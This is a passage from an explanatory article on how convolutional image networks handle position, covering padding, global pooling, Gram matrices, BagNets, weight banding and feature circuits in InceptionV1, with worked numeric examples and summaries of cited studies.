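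Newer designs have not removed the problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports measurements on XCiT, a family of vision transformers, using wrap-around shifts of ImageNet photographs. The smaller of two models kept its prediction for 83.7% of images after a random whole-pixel shift, and the larger for 91.4%. The larger model classified 82.0% of unshifted images correctly, but only 70.9% under the worst whole-pixel shift for each image. With adaptive sampling, it kept its prediction for 100% of images after whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% after half-pixel shifts. A version designed to prevent aliasing throughout reached 99.5% for whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% for half-pixel shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), citing earlier studies, still describes the VGG and ResNet families of convolutional networks as vulnerable to one-pixel shifts.

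### How zero padding marks the border

At the edge of an image, part of a filter extends over positions that have no pixels. Networks commonly fill these with zeros, so that the feature map keeps the size of its input. Suppose that the input is a blank white row of eight 1s and that each layer adds every value to its two neighbours, with zeros beyond both ends:

| Layer | Responses |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
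| 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 9 8 5 |
| 3 | 13 22 26 27 27 26 22 13 |

On a ring, all the responses in a layer would be equal. With zero padding, the border's effect spreads one position further inward at each layer. After three layers, a response of 22 can occur only one position in from an end, even though the image is the same at every position.

Padding can also make a layer miss a feature on one side of the image. On a row with zero padding, the rise detector outputs 3 for a peak of height 3 at the last position. It doesn't respond to the same peak at the first position, because the rise happens just before the row begins, where the layer has no output. The output therefore depends on the peak's location even after taking the maximum over all positions, which is 3 for the peak at the last position and 0 for the peak at the first.

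Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can learn to use border effects to tell where a patch is. They placed the same patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network to distinguish the two cases. A single 5-by-5 filter with zero padding, followed by a maximum over all positions, distinguished them perfectly.

They then tested how far from the border a network can still recognize location. They placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with an increasingly wide black margin. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from any pixel in a 224-pixel image to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels). Networks trained directly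 on the task succeeded at the greatest distances. Frozen filters from ImageNet training worked farther from the border than random ones, so ordinary training on photographs had produced filters that carry location information inward from the border.

Another of their experiments tested whether a network learns the arrangement of two blocks or their absolute position. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to report which one was on the left. In training, all the images with red on the left had the blocks near the top, and all the others had them near the bottom. A network could therefore succeed by learning the left-right order or by learning the height. One test set kept this link and the other reversed it:

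| Treatment of the border | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network seemed to have learned the task almost perfectly, but it relied mostly on height in the image. High accuracy on a task about arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a network uses arrangement, unless the test rules out absolute position as a cue.

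Leaving out the padding made the dependence on position worse, because a filter that stays inside the image covers the edge pixels fewer times than the rest. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel, which makes the output larger than the input. Wrap-around padding also treats all positions equally, but it places pixels from opposite edges next to each other. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest that this false content explains its lower accuracy.

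Removing position information is not always desirable, since sofas tend to appear low in photographs and skies high. Kayhan and van Gemert found that removing it helped most clearly when training data was scarce. With 50 images per class, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 26.4% to 31.1%. With ample data, ResNet-50 performed about equally with and without full convolution.

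### Reading position from feature maps

The experiments with blocks show that networks can use position when it helps with the task. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, asked whether networks trained only to name objects retain information about position. They froze the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained a small readout, a single 3-by-3 convolution without padding, on the feature maps. The readout had to produce the same target for every photograph, such as a smooth ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right, so it needed information about position.

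For this ramp, the rank correlation between output and target was 0.74 with VGG-16 features and 0.93 with ResNet-152 features, compared with 0.01 for a readout applied directly to the pixels. On plain white images, the figures were 0.87 and 0.99. A white image contains nothing that indicates position, so the information must come from how the network treats the border. Other researchers have recovered position by reconstructing images from activations.

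Position was easier to read from deeper layers. The correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block of VGG-16 to 0.66 for the fifth. Deeper layers have more channels, which makes position easier to read, but the correlation also rose from 0.61 to 0.66 between the fourth and fifth blocks, which have the same number of channels. The rise with depth fits the spread of the border's effect in the white row.

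When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG-16, the correlation for the left-to-right ramp fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They conclude that zero padding is the main source of position information. Some of the remaining correlation may have come from image content, because photographers tend to place certain things in certain parts of the frame. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), by Islam, Kowal and colleagues, reports a larger set of experiments and concludes more strongly that a network without padding cannot encode position. The blocks experiment, in which the network without padding depended entirely on location, does not contradict this, because it measures something different. Without padding, a white image gives identical responses everywhere, so the feature maps contain no label for each position, but the pooled output can still depend on whether a feature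 lies too close to the edge for the filter to cover it fully.

### Position that survives averaging

Global average pooling discards where the responses lie within each feature map, but if different channels respond in different parts of the image, their means still show where a feature was.

The rise detector and its mirror image are enough to show this. One responds just before a peak, where the input rises, and the other just after it, where the input falls. On a row with zero padding, a single peak of height 3 gives these sums:

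| Position of the peak | Rise channel | Fall channel |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 |
| In the middle | 3 | 3 |
| Last | 3 | 0 |

The pair of sums identifies each end of the row, even though the pooling is permutation invariant, because the border turned position into a difference between channels before the pooling.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), by Islam and co-authors, reports evidence that standard networks such as ResNet-18 can preserve position through global average pooling by encoding it in the order of their channels. In one test, the network had to identify which cell of a grid contained an image after this pooling. In another, the researchers shuffled the channels before the final classification. This harmed the identification of location more than the recognition of objects, so they concluded that position depends on which channel carries which response. The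 result shows that a network can preserve position in this way when a task requires it, but not how strongly an ordinary object classifier uses that information.

### Measuring the equivariance that networks learn

Since downsampling and padding both weaken the built-in property, the amount of equivariance in a trained network depends partly on what it has learned. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measure it layer by layer. They transform an image, compute its feature maps, and compare them with transformed versions of the original maps. For channel c, the score is

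max over c′ of S( f(Tx)_c , (T f(x))_c′ )

where S is a measure of similarity and c′ runs over all the channels in the layer. Taking the maximum allows a feature to move to a different channel when the image changes, as a detector for vertical edges might match one for horizontal edges after a quarter turn. A second score, which they call invariance, requires the match to be with the same channel.

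S uses correlation instead of the more common cosine similarity because cosine similarity depends on average activation, which varies from layer to layer. For example, the feature maps 1 0 and 0 1 have their responses in opposite places, and their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every response gives 11 10 and 10 11, whose cosine similarity is above 0.99, although the pattern hasn't changed. The correlation is −1 in both cases. Cosine similarity can therefore make one layer appear more equivariant than another only because its average activation is higher.

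With this measure, Bruintjes and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, a related design, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs shifted diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels. The convolutional networks were more equivariant in their early and middle layers. Models with higher translation equivariance in these layers tended to be somewhat more accurate, but six models are too few to establish whether one leads to the other.

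On CIFAR-10, random cropping during training increased translation equivariance in the middle and late layers of a ResNet and in its final output. RandAugment, which applies a random mix of image changes, did the same, while horizontal flips made no clear difference. Making a network wider reduced the equivariance of its internal layers but left the invariance of its output about the same. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that smaller networks need more efficient representations and so learn more equivariant features.

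For translation, the two scores were identical in all the models they tested, and they conclude that these networks do not represent different shifts in different channels. This result and the finding that position survives global average pooling can both hold if channels mostly keep their features when an image shifts but respond slightly differently depending on where those features are. The equivariance score would detect a shifted feature that matched another channel better than its own, and it averages over all the channels in a layer. A readout can recover position from slight differences in how strongly a few channels respond near the borders, which would hardly affect that average.

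### Horizontal bands in the last layers

The weights of some networks have a pattern that may carry position through pooling. In *Weight Banding*, published in the online journal *Distill*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined the filters in the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers. They used factorization to reduce each filter's hundreds of input channels to three groups, which they displayed in red, green and blue. Nearly all the filters in the last layer showed horizontal stripes, while filters elsewhere in the networks varied widely. *Visualizing Weights*, also in *Distill*, describes such stripes in the last few layers of networks that end in global average pooling.

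A striped filter gives weight to one group of channels in its upper rows and to another in its lower rows. It could respond strongly to sky above grass and weakly to grass above sky, whatever the boundary's horizontal position. The channel's mean would still reflect this vertical order. Petrov and colleagues therefore propose that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove. In this account, the filters encode relative height. Zero padding may add some information about absolute height, because the final maps of these networks are often only seven positions high, and a filter five positions high overlaps the padding in four of the seven rows.

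Petrov and colleagues tested the idea by changing how networks are trained and built. When they rotated all the training photographs by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical, so their direction comes from the photographs, not from a software fault. The bands disappeared when they removed global average pooling from a simplified network, so that its final layer had separate weights for every position. Both changes had the same effects in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. AlexNet, an earlier design without global average pooling, has no bands in its last convolutional layer, but the weights of the fully connected layer that follows vary strongly with height.

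Two results fit the explanation less well. VGG-19 kept its bands after the researchers removed the pooling, although rotating the photographs also rotated the bands. In another version of the simplified network, the researchers averaged the final maps only horizontally, so the classifier still received information about vertical position. The bands disappeared from the last layer, as the explanation predicts, but clear bands remained in the layer before it, which the researchers had not expected.

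## What spatial pooling discards

Global average pooling and global max pooling are permutation invariant because reordering the positions of a feature map changes neither the mean nor the maximum of each channel. After either operation, later layers can locate a feature only from the position information that border effects encode across channels.

Global average and max pooling also lose information about the responses. The maps 3 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 0 have the same mean, so an average cannot distinguish one strong response from three weak ones. The maps 3 0 0 0 and 3 3 3 3 have the same maximum, so a maximum does not show how often a feature occurs. Both operations treat each channel separately, so reordering the positions in one channel but not the others does not change the result. They therefore discard which features occur together as well as where they occur. Pooling over small blocks,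 such as 2 by 2, loses position only within each block.

Older designs instead flatten the last feature maps into one long list of responses, and a fully connected layer weighs each of them separately:

score = b + Σ W[c, k] · z[c, k]

where z[c, k] is the response of channel c at position k, and the sum runs over all channels and positions. Suppose that a mouth channel has four positions, one above another, and that the score for "face" gives them the weights −1, 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom. A mouth response of 3 adds 6 to the score at the bottom and subtracts 3 at the top. Average pooling followed by a linear layer is the special case in which all the positions of a channel share one weight. If the weight on the mean is 2, the same response adds 1.5 wherever it lies. A flattened network could learn equal weights too, but only from training images that show the feature in many positions.

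### Gram matrices keep which features coincide

A richer summary is the Gram matrix, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used to describe textures. It has one entry for each pair of channels i and j in a layer. To compute the entry, multiply the two channels' responses at each position and add up the products:

G[i, j] = Σ F[i, k] · F[j, k]

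Here F[i, k] is the response of channel i at position k. Each diagonal entry (i = j) is the sum of that channel's squared responses. The other entries, the cross terms, are large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions.

The table shows the entries for two channels, a and b, with four positions each:

| Change | a | b | G[a, a] | G[b, b] | G[a, b] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 2 0 | 0 1 2 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
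| Both channels reversed | 0 2 0 1 | 0 2 1 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Only b reordered | 1 0 2 0 | 2 1 0 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

At first, both channels have their strongest response at the third position, which contributes 2 · 2 = 4 to the cross term. Reordering both channels in the same way keeps these responses together, so every entry stays the same. Reordering only b separates them, and the cross term falls to 2. The mean of each channel is 0.75 in all three rows, so average pooling would give the same output for each row.

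In the face with swapped features, an eye channel and a mouth channel with small receptive fields respond in different places both before and after the swap. Their cross term in the Gram matrix is zero both times, so the matrix does not show that the mouth is now on top. A channel in a deeper layer may have a receptive field that covers both parts. If it responds to eyes above a mouth, the swap changes its responses and therefore the Gram matrix. The matrix thus discards where responses occur but can keep the arrangement of features within one receptive field.

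The Gram matrix does not record every response exactly, either. A channel with the responses 3 0 0 0 and one with 2 2 1 0 both have 9 on the diagonal. A cross term of zero can also arise in several ways, as *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) points out: both features may be absent, one may be absent, or both may be present but never together. The diagonal entries distinguish these cases, since a channel's own entry is zero only if it never responds. The paper still argues, informally, that many zeros leave too much freedom in the search for a matching image, and it reports better results after shifting the responses so that they center on zero. Subtracting the mean of 0.75 from every response in the table turns the cross term of 4 into 1.75 and the cross term of 2 into −0.25, so the sign of a cross term now shows whether the features coincide more or less than average.

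### Textures as pictures of what the summary preserves

Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix to generate new images of a texture, such as pebbles, from a single example. They passed the example through VGG-19, a network trained to classify objects, and computed Gram matrices for several layers. Then they passed an image of random noise through the same network and measured how far its Gram matrices were from the example's. For a layer with N channels and M positions, the error is

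E = Σ (G[i, j] − Ĝ[i, j])² / (4N²M²)

where G belongs to the example, Ĝ to the new image, and the sum runs over all pairs of channels. The method adds up the errors of the chosen layers, computes how each pixel affects the total, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. After many repetitions, the noise has become an image with nearly the same Gram matrices. Nothing in the error refers to where a feature lies, so the image shows what the summary determines and leaves the rest to chance.

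Textures generated from only the first layer looked much like noise. Adding layers up to the fourth pooling layer gave natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. When Gatys and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept small regions intact but scrambled the scene as a whole. Including deeper layers made the intact regions larger. They attribute this to the receptive field, which in VGG-19 grows from 3 pixels wide in the first layer to 124 at the fourth pooling layer. The method had trouble with very regular structures such as brick walls.

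These pictures also kept some information about absolute position. One source image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the synthesized versions had the box in the same area. Gatys and colleagues found channels in the network that responded strongly only along the edges of the image, and they suspected that zero padding was the cause. A Gram matrix can record that such a channel and a yellow feature are active together, which is enough to keep the box near an edge.

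The full model up to the fourth pooling layer has about 852,000 values to match, but far fewer can be enough. Using one layer at each scale reduces the number to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality, and compressing the channels first reduces it to about 10,000. Even the plain averages of 1,024 channels produced textures that Gatys and colleagues found interesting, although averages do not record which channels respond at the same place. One likely reason is that a channel in a deeper layer already responds to a combination of simpler features, so its average depends on how they fit together locally.

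It is less clear how much the result depends on training. Gatys and colleagues concluded that learned filters were crucial because synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights. However, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports high-quality textures from a single layer of random filters, so neither training nor depth is necessary. A convincing synthesized texture is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

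Gatys and colleagues also tested whether the Gram matrix retains enough information to identify objects. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs. With the matrix from the fifth and last pooling layer, the correct class was among the classifier's top five for 87.7% of the test images (top-5 accuracy), compared with 88.6% for the full network. They argue that this is expected, because convolutional features shift with the image while an object's identity does not depend on its position.

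VGG-19 may still use the arrangement of parts despite this result. At the last pooling layer, its receptive field is 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image, so a single response can already reflect how the parts fit together. The classifier also had many values to use, since a Gram matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, while the layer itself has only 25,088 responses. Because the classifier was new, its accuracy shows what information the matrix retains, but not what VGG-19's own output uses.

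Gram matrices only partly match human perception of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices in 12 networks for 5,640 texture images, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "blotchy". They then used an algorithm to group the images into 47 clusters by Gram matrix similarity. Knowing an image's cluster gave at most about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about its class. Deeper layers generally gave more information. The matrices may contain some of the missing information in a form that this kind of clustering does not find.

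The best-known application is style transfer. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) describes how to search for an image that matches the Gram matrices of a painting and the unpooled feature maps of a photograph, so the arrangement comes from the photograph.

### Why the method works poorly with residual networks

Texture synthesis and style transfer from Gram matrices work well with VGG networks but poorly with ResNets, whose residual connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. Researchers have found explanations for this difference that don't require ResNets to represent images in a less texture-like way.

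*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network. The two networks differed only in their weights, but the robust one transferred style far better. Nakano suggested that ordinary ResNets rely on patterns that make no sense to people, and that matching these patterns therefore produces poor images. He left VGG's special success unexplained, since studies had found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNets.

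Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, attribute ResNet's poor style transfer to its residual connections. They used random weights, which removes any effect of training. Deleting the residual connections from a ResNet-50 greatly improved its results, and adding residual connections to a VGG-like network ruined its results. Because each block adds to what it receives, a large response can keep growing from layer to layer. In deep layers, a few very large responses dominate the Gram matrix.

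Squaring the errors makes this worse. If one entry of the matrix is 100 and another is 1, missing the first by 5% adds 25 to the error, while missing the second completely adds 1. The search therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and neglects the others. Wang and colleagues evened out the responses with a softmax function before computing the error, which improved style transfer in ResNets and other networks without changing their weights. A poor texture from a ResNet can thus result from how the search measures error, and is not evidence that the network's features keep the global arrangement.

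### BagNet, a classifier built to ignore distant arrangement

If a network with permutation-invariant pooling also has small receptive fields, its output cannot depend on how distant parts of the image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* to find out how accurate it could be.

Their model builds on the bag-of-words model, which counts how often each word occurs in a document and ignores word order. Bag-of-features models do the same with small pieces of an image, and before deep learning they reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge replaced the hand-designed features with features from a modified ResNet-50. They changed some strides and turned most of its 3-by-3 filters into 1-by-1 filters, which combine the channels at one position without widening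 the receptive field. The three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, are named for the width of their final receptive fields in pixels.

A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch of that size. A linear classifier converts them into evidence for each class, which gives one heatmap per class, and the network averages each heatmap to obtain the class score. Since both steps are linear, their order does not matter:

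(1/M) Σ w · f(k) = w · ( (1/M) Σ f(k) )

where f(k) holds the features of patch k and w the weights for one class. The left side averages the evidence and the right side classifies the average features. An ordinary ResNet does the latter, so the small receptive field is the essential difference. (Class activation maps rest on the same identity.) In a BagNet, each value in the heatmap depends on one small patch, and its contribution to the score is exact.

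BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. BagNet-33 reached 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the image. The strength of the evidence from each patch mattered little. At some thresholds, replacing the values in BagNet-33's heatmaps with 0 or 1 left its accuracy within 3–4% of the original, so counting patches was nearly enough to classify images. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50 because their small patches require less downsampling, and they processed about 155 images per second compared with its 570.

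The most influential patches help explain the high accuracy. ImageNet photographs of the tench, a large fish, often show an angler holding it up, and BagNets identified the class partly from fingers in front of a greenish background. They identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on the cover, so they confused flamingos with storks and book jackets with printed T-shirts. In a photograph of a cleaver, the edges of green cucumber slices led both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 to predict "Granny Smith", a kind of apple. Brendel and Bethge note that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

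BagNets still respond to arrangement on a small scale. A 33-pixel patch may contain an eye next to a beak, and swapping the two would change the patch's features. Shuffling the tiles of an image can also change the score, because it alters the patches that cross tile borders.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble a BagNet

BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs without relating distant parts, but other networks might reach similar answers in a different way. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several tests. The correlation between a BagNet's class scores and those of VGG-16 was 0.88 for BagNet-33, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.70 for BagNet-9. The networks also tended to make more errors on the same classes.

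A more direct test would shuffle local features without altering them, but overlapping receptive fields make this nearly impossible. Brendel and Bethge approximated it with texture synthesis, turning photographs into scrambled versions with matching Gram matrices. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognize, but VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge concluded that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features instead of global shape.

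That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the test favours VGG-16. The synthesis preserves features that a VGG network computes, and Gatys and colleagues had already used a trained classifier to show how much these statistics reveal about object class. People don't have this advantage, because the method does not try to match the features they use. The test does show that VGG-16 can identify the correct class from many different global arrangements. Brendel and Bethge could not run the equivalent test on ResNets and DenseNets, because the synthesis works poorly with them.

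Another test measured whether distant parts of an image interact. Let dᵢ be the drop in the class score after masking patch i alone, and D the drop after masking all the chosen patches together. For a BagNet, if the patches are farther apart than its receptive field is wide,

D = Σ dᵢ

since no response depends on two masked patches. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which masked about a quarter of the image. They then measured how well the two sides of the equation correlated for different patch sizes. In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

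The test supports the claim that VGG-16 combines evidence from distant regions almost additively, but it does not establish permutation invariance. A linear layer on a flattened map of small-field features also satisfies the equation, although it gives every position its own weight. A nonlinear function of pooled averages ignores position, yet it may violate the equation. High correlation is also a weaker condition than equality, because D could always be half of the sum and still correlate with it perfectly.

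Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels that most influenced a BagNet's predictions, about 13% of the image. With patches selected using BagNet-17, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16 but only to 0.37 for ResNet-152. The small regions that influence BagNets therefore also influence the other two networks, but ResNet-152 compensates better for their loss, possibly because it takes larger spatial relationships into account. These results make a bag-of-features account quite plausible for VGG-16 but less complete for deeper networks.

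### Pooling before the last layer

BagNets keep receptive fields small all the way to the final average. Fan, Xian and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, instead applied global average pooling partway through ordinary networks and replaced the remaining convolutions with fully connected layers, which then had no positions to relate. They trained each modified network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. For VGG-16, the share of images classified correctly was:

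| Convolutional layers replaced, counting from the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1% |
| 31% | 73.8% |
| 54% | 70.7% |
| 77% | 56.8% |

The reported ImageNet results are for smaller changes. Replacing the last 10% of ResNet-152's layers reduced its accuracy from 77.7% to 76.9% and its weight count from 60.2 million to 52.9 million.

These networks learned to do without positions in the later layers, but an ordinary network may still use them. Fan and colleagues shuffled the feature maps in the last 30% of VGG-16's layers. A network trained with this shuffling reached 74.07% on CIFAR-100, almost exactly the normal accuracy, while one trained normally and shuffled only during testing fell to 23.49%. The lost arrangement may not account for the entire fall, because they shuffled each channel separately. This also disrupts which features occur together at the same position, information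 that a Gram matrix preserves.

Position matters more when the task is to locate objects. Fan and colleagues trained two object detectors, one with shuffling in the last layer of its feature network. Both gave the correct class for about 73% of their predictions, but the share with a correct class and a badly placed box was 28.4% with shuffling, compared with 14.2% without it.

### Where ignoring position helps

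In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. For learning from images, researchers often use Impala-CNN, a 15-layer convolutional network that flattens its last feature maps. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) created Impoola-CNN by inserting global average pooling before Impala-CNN's final linear layer.

Pooling each of the last maps to one number makes the network much smaller. For a 64-by-64-pixel game image, the last maps of the standard Impala-CNN have 8 by 8 positions and 32 channels, or 2,048 responses. Connecting them to 256 outputs takes 524,288 weights, and this layer holds 84% of the network's parameters. With pooling, the layer receives 32 numbers and needs 8,192 weights. With twice as many channels, pooling shrinks the whole network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488.

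Trumpp and colleagues tested both designs on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In the easier setting, the networks trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. The largest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher than the largest Impala-CNN and had 35% fewer parameters. The two designs' scores were much closer on the training levels, so pooling mainly helped the networks generalize to new levels. Impoola-CNN also did better in a harder setting and with a second learning algorithm.

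The improvement probably doesn't come only from having fewer parameters. Trumpp and colleagues replaced the average with a learned filter that also reduces each map to one number but gives every position its own weight. The final linear layer was then the same size as in Impoola-CNN, yet the network performed much worse. They also measured sensitivity to position by shifting the characters in a game against a fixed background and recording how much the network's action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed greatly for Impala-CNN and for the network with the learned filter, but stayed fairly stable for Impoola-CNN. Global max pooling reduced the sensitivity less than averaging did.

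An agent can play well after averaging each feature map over all positions, even though avoiding an enemy requires knowing which side it is on. Each response in the last maps has a receptive field wide enough to cover the entire 64-pixel image. The layers before pooling can therefore detect that an enemy is to the left of the player, and the average can preserve this as a strong response in a particular channel. Pooling then makes it easier to apply the same rule wherever the two characters are on the screen.

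Full averaging helped most in games where the player moves around the screen. In others, the view follows the player, so a character's position in the image also gives its position relative to the player. In one comparison, Impala-CNN did better in two of the three games of this kind, Coinrun and Ninja, especially early in training, but its advantage shrank in the harder setting. Averaging each quarter of the map separately, which keeps a coarse record of position, matched Impala-CNN in these games and outperformed it in the rest, though it scored lower there than full averaging.

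## How deeper filters detect the arrangement of parts

A network that ends in global average pooling can still tell a car from the same parts stacked in the wrong order, provided that an earlier layer has already checked the order. Suppose that one channel responds to car windows and another to wheels, each with a response of 1. A filter in the next layer combines them at every position i of a column, counted from the top:

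c[i] = max(0, window[i] + wheel[i + 1] − 1)

The filter adds the window response at one position to the wheel response one step below it. The bias of −1 cancels the response to either part alone, so the result is positive only when both parts appear in these positions.

| Arrangement | Window channel | Wheel channel | Filter response c | Sum of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window above wheel | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
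| The same pair, one step higher | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Wheel above window | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Window two steps above wheel | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The layer is translation equivariant, since the response moves up with the car. It is also sensitive to the arrangement of parts, since swapping them removes the response. If the network averaged the window and wheel channels directly, all four rows would give the same output. The four rows would also have the same Gram matrix, because the two channels never respond at the same position.

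A filter can pass information about order through average pooling only if a nonlinear step comes between them. Without it, the sum over all positions would be the total window response plus the total wheel response minus a constant, whatever the order of the parts (apart from border effects). More generally, the average output of a purely linear convolution depends only on the averages of its input channels.

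Real responses vary in strength, which makes the test less strict. If the wheel response is 3 instead of 1, a window above the wheel gives a sum of 3, but a wheel above the window or a wheel alone still gives 2. The correct order then produces the strongest response, but not the only one. The filter also requires an exact spacing between the parts, which is unrealistic. A filter five positions high can respond to cars of various heights if it has positive window weights throughout its upper rows and positive wheel weights throughout its lower rows, but it is then less able to distinguish small differences in spacing.

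Pooling afterwards removes the location of the pair. A sum of 1 shows that a window is above a wheel somewhere in the image, but not whether the car is to the left or right of a house. Another filter would have to detect that before the pooling.

### Cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

Filters like this occur in trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, by reading the weights that connect its features into groups they call circuits. In a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, they found a unit that detects cars. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of the filter and for wheels at the bottom.

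In the next layer, the car response feeds into several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and no unit detects cars as cleanly. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since a later layer can separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Because one of these units responds to both, a picture made for it may combine parts of a car and a dog, even if the network detected the car from correctly arranged parts.

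The same network has a more elaborate circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left and a mirrored set detects heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. The weights also depend on position. For example, units that detect a head joined to a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck.

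A simpler design could detect dogs without this separation, by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. To compare the two designs, take an eye response of 1 and snout responses of 1 on either side of it:

left = max(0, snout to the left + eye − 1)

right = max(0, snout to the right + eye − 1)

either = max(0, left − right) + max(0, right − left)

jumble = max(0, all nearby snouts + eye − 1)

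| Arrangement | Left | Right | Either | Jumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout to the left of the eye | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout to the right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snouts on both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both final units respond to a head whichever way it faces, but only the jumble unit responds when the snout is above the eye. It also responds most strongly to the head with two snouts, while mutual inhibition in the other design eliminates any response to that head. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more sophisticated design. They also mention more direct connections from parts of heads to the later detectors, which bypass the left and right units, so the invariant detector may also respond somewhat to a jumbled head.

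For the invariant dog-head unit, feature visualization produces a head with impossible geometry, although photographs that excite the unit confirm that it detects dogs. This can happen because the circuit makes the unit respond to several views, and an image optimized for the unit can mix those views even if each has its own detector for the arrangement of its parts.

The evidence for the dog-head circuit comes mainly from its weights, and *Zoom In* describes editing those weights as a test still to be done. The evidence for curve detectors in an earlier layer is much stronger. These respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and detect arrangement on a small scale. Each is connected to simpler curve detectors by a 5-by-5 grid of weights, in which the positive weights lie along a curve. A short piece of curve excites the detector if it lies on this path and has the right orientation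 for its position, while a piece with the opposite curvature inhibits it.

Besides reading the weights, Olah and colleagues optimized images for these units, collected photographs that excited them, drew synthetic curves and rotated the stimuli. As they rotated a curve, one detector's response weakened and the response of the detector for the next orientation strengthened. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes curve detectors built by hand on the same principles. These artificial units responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This similarity is good evidence that the weights implement the proposed arrangement, but the parts here are pieces of a line, which are much simpler than the parts of a head.

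### Families of transformed features

The mirrored dog-head units are an example of a common pattern. In their article on naturally occurring equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe many units in InceptionV1 that detect transformed copies of the same feature. The kinds of copy vary with depth:

| Transformation | Examples | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines and edges | Early layers |
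| Change of size | Circles | Small ones in early layers, large ones later |
| Change of hue | One colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Mirror reflection | Dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a person beside an animal | Middle layers |

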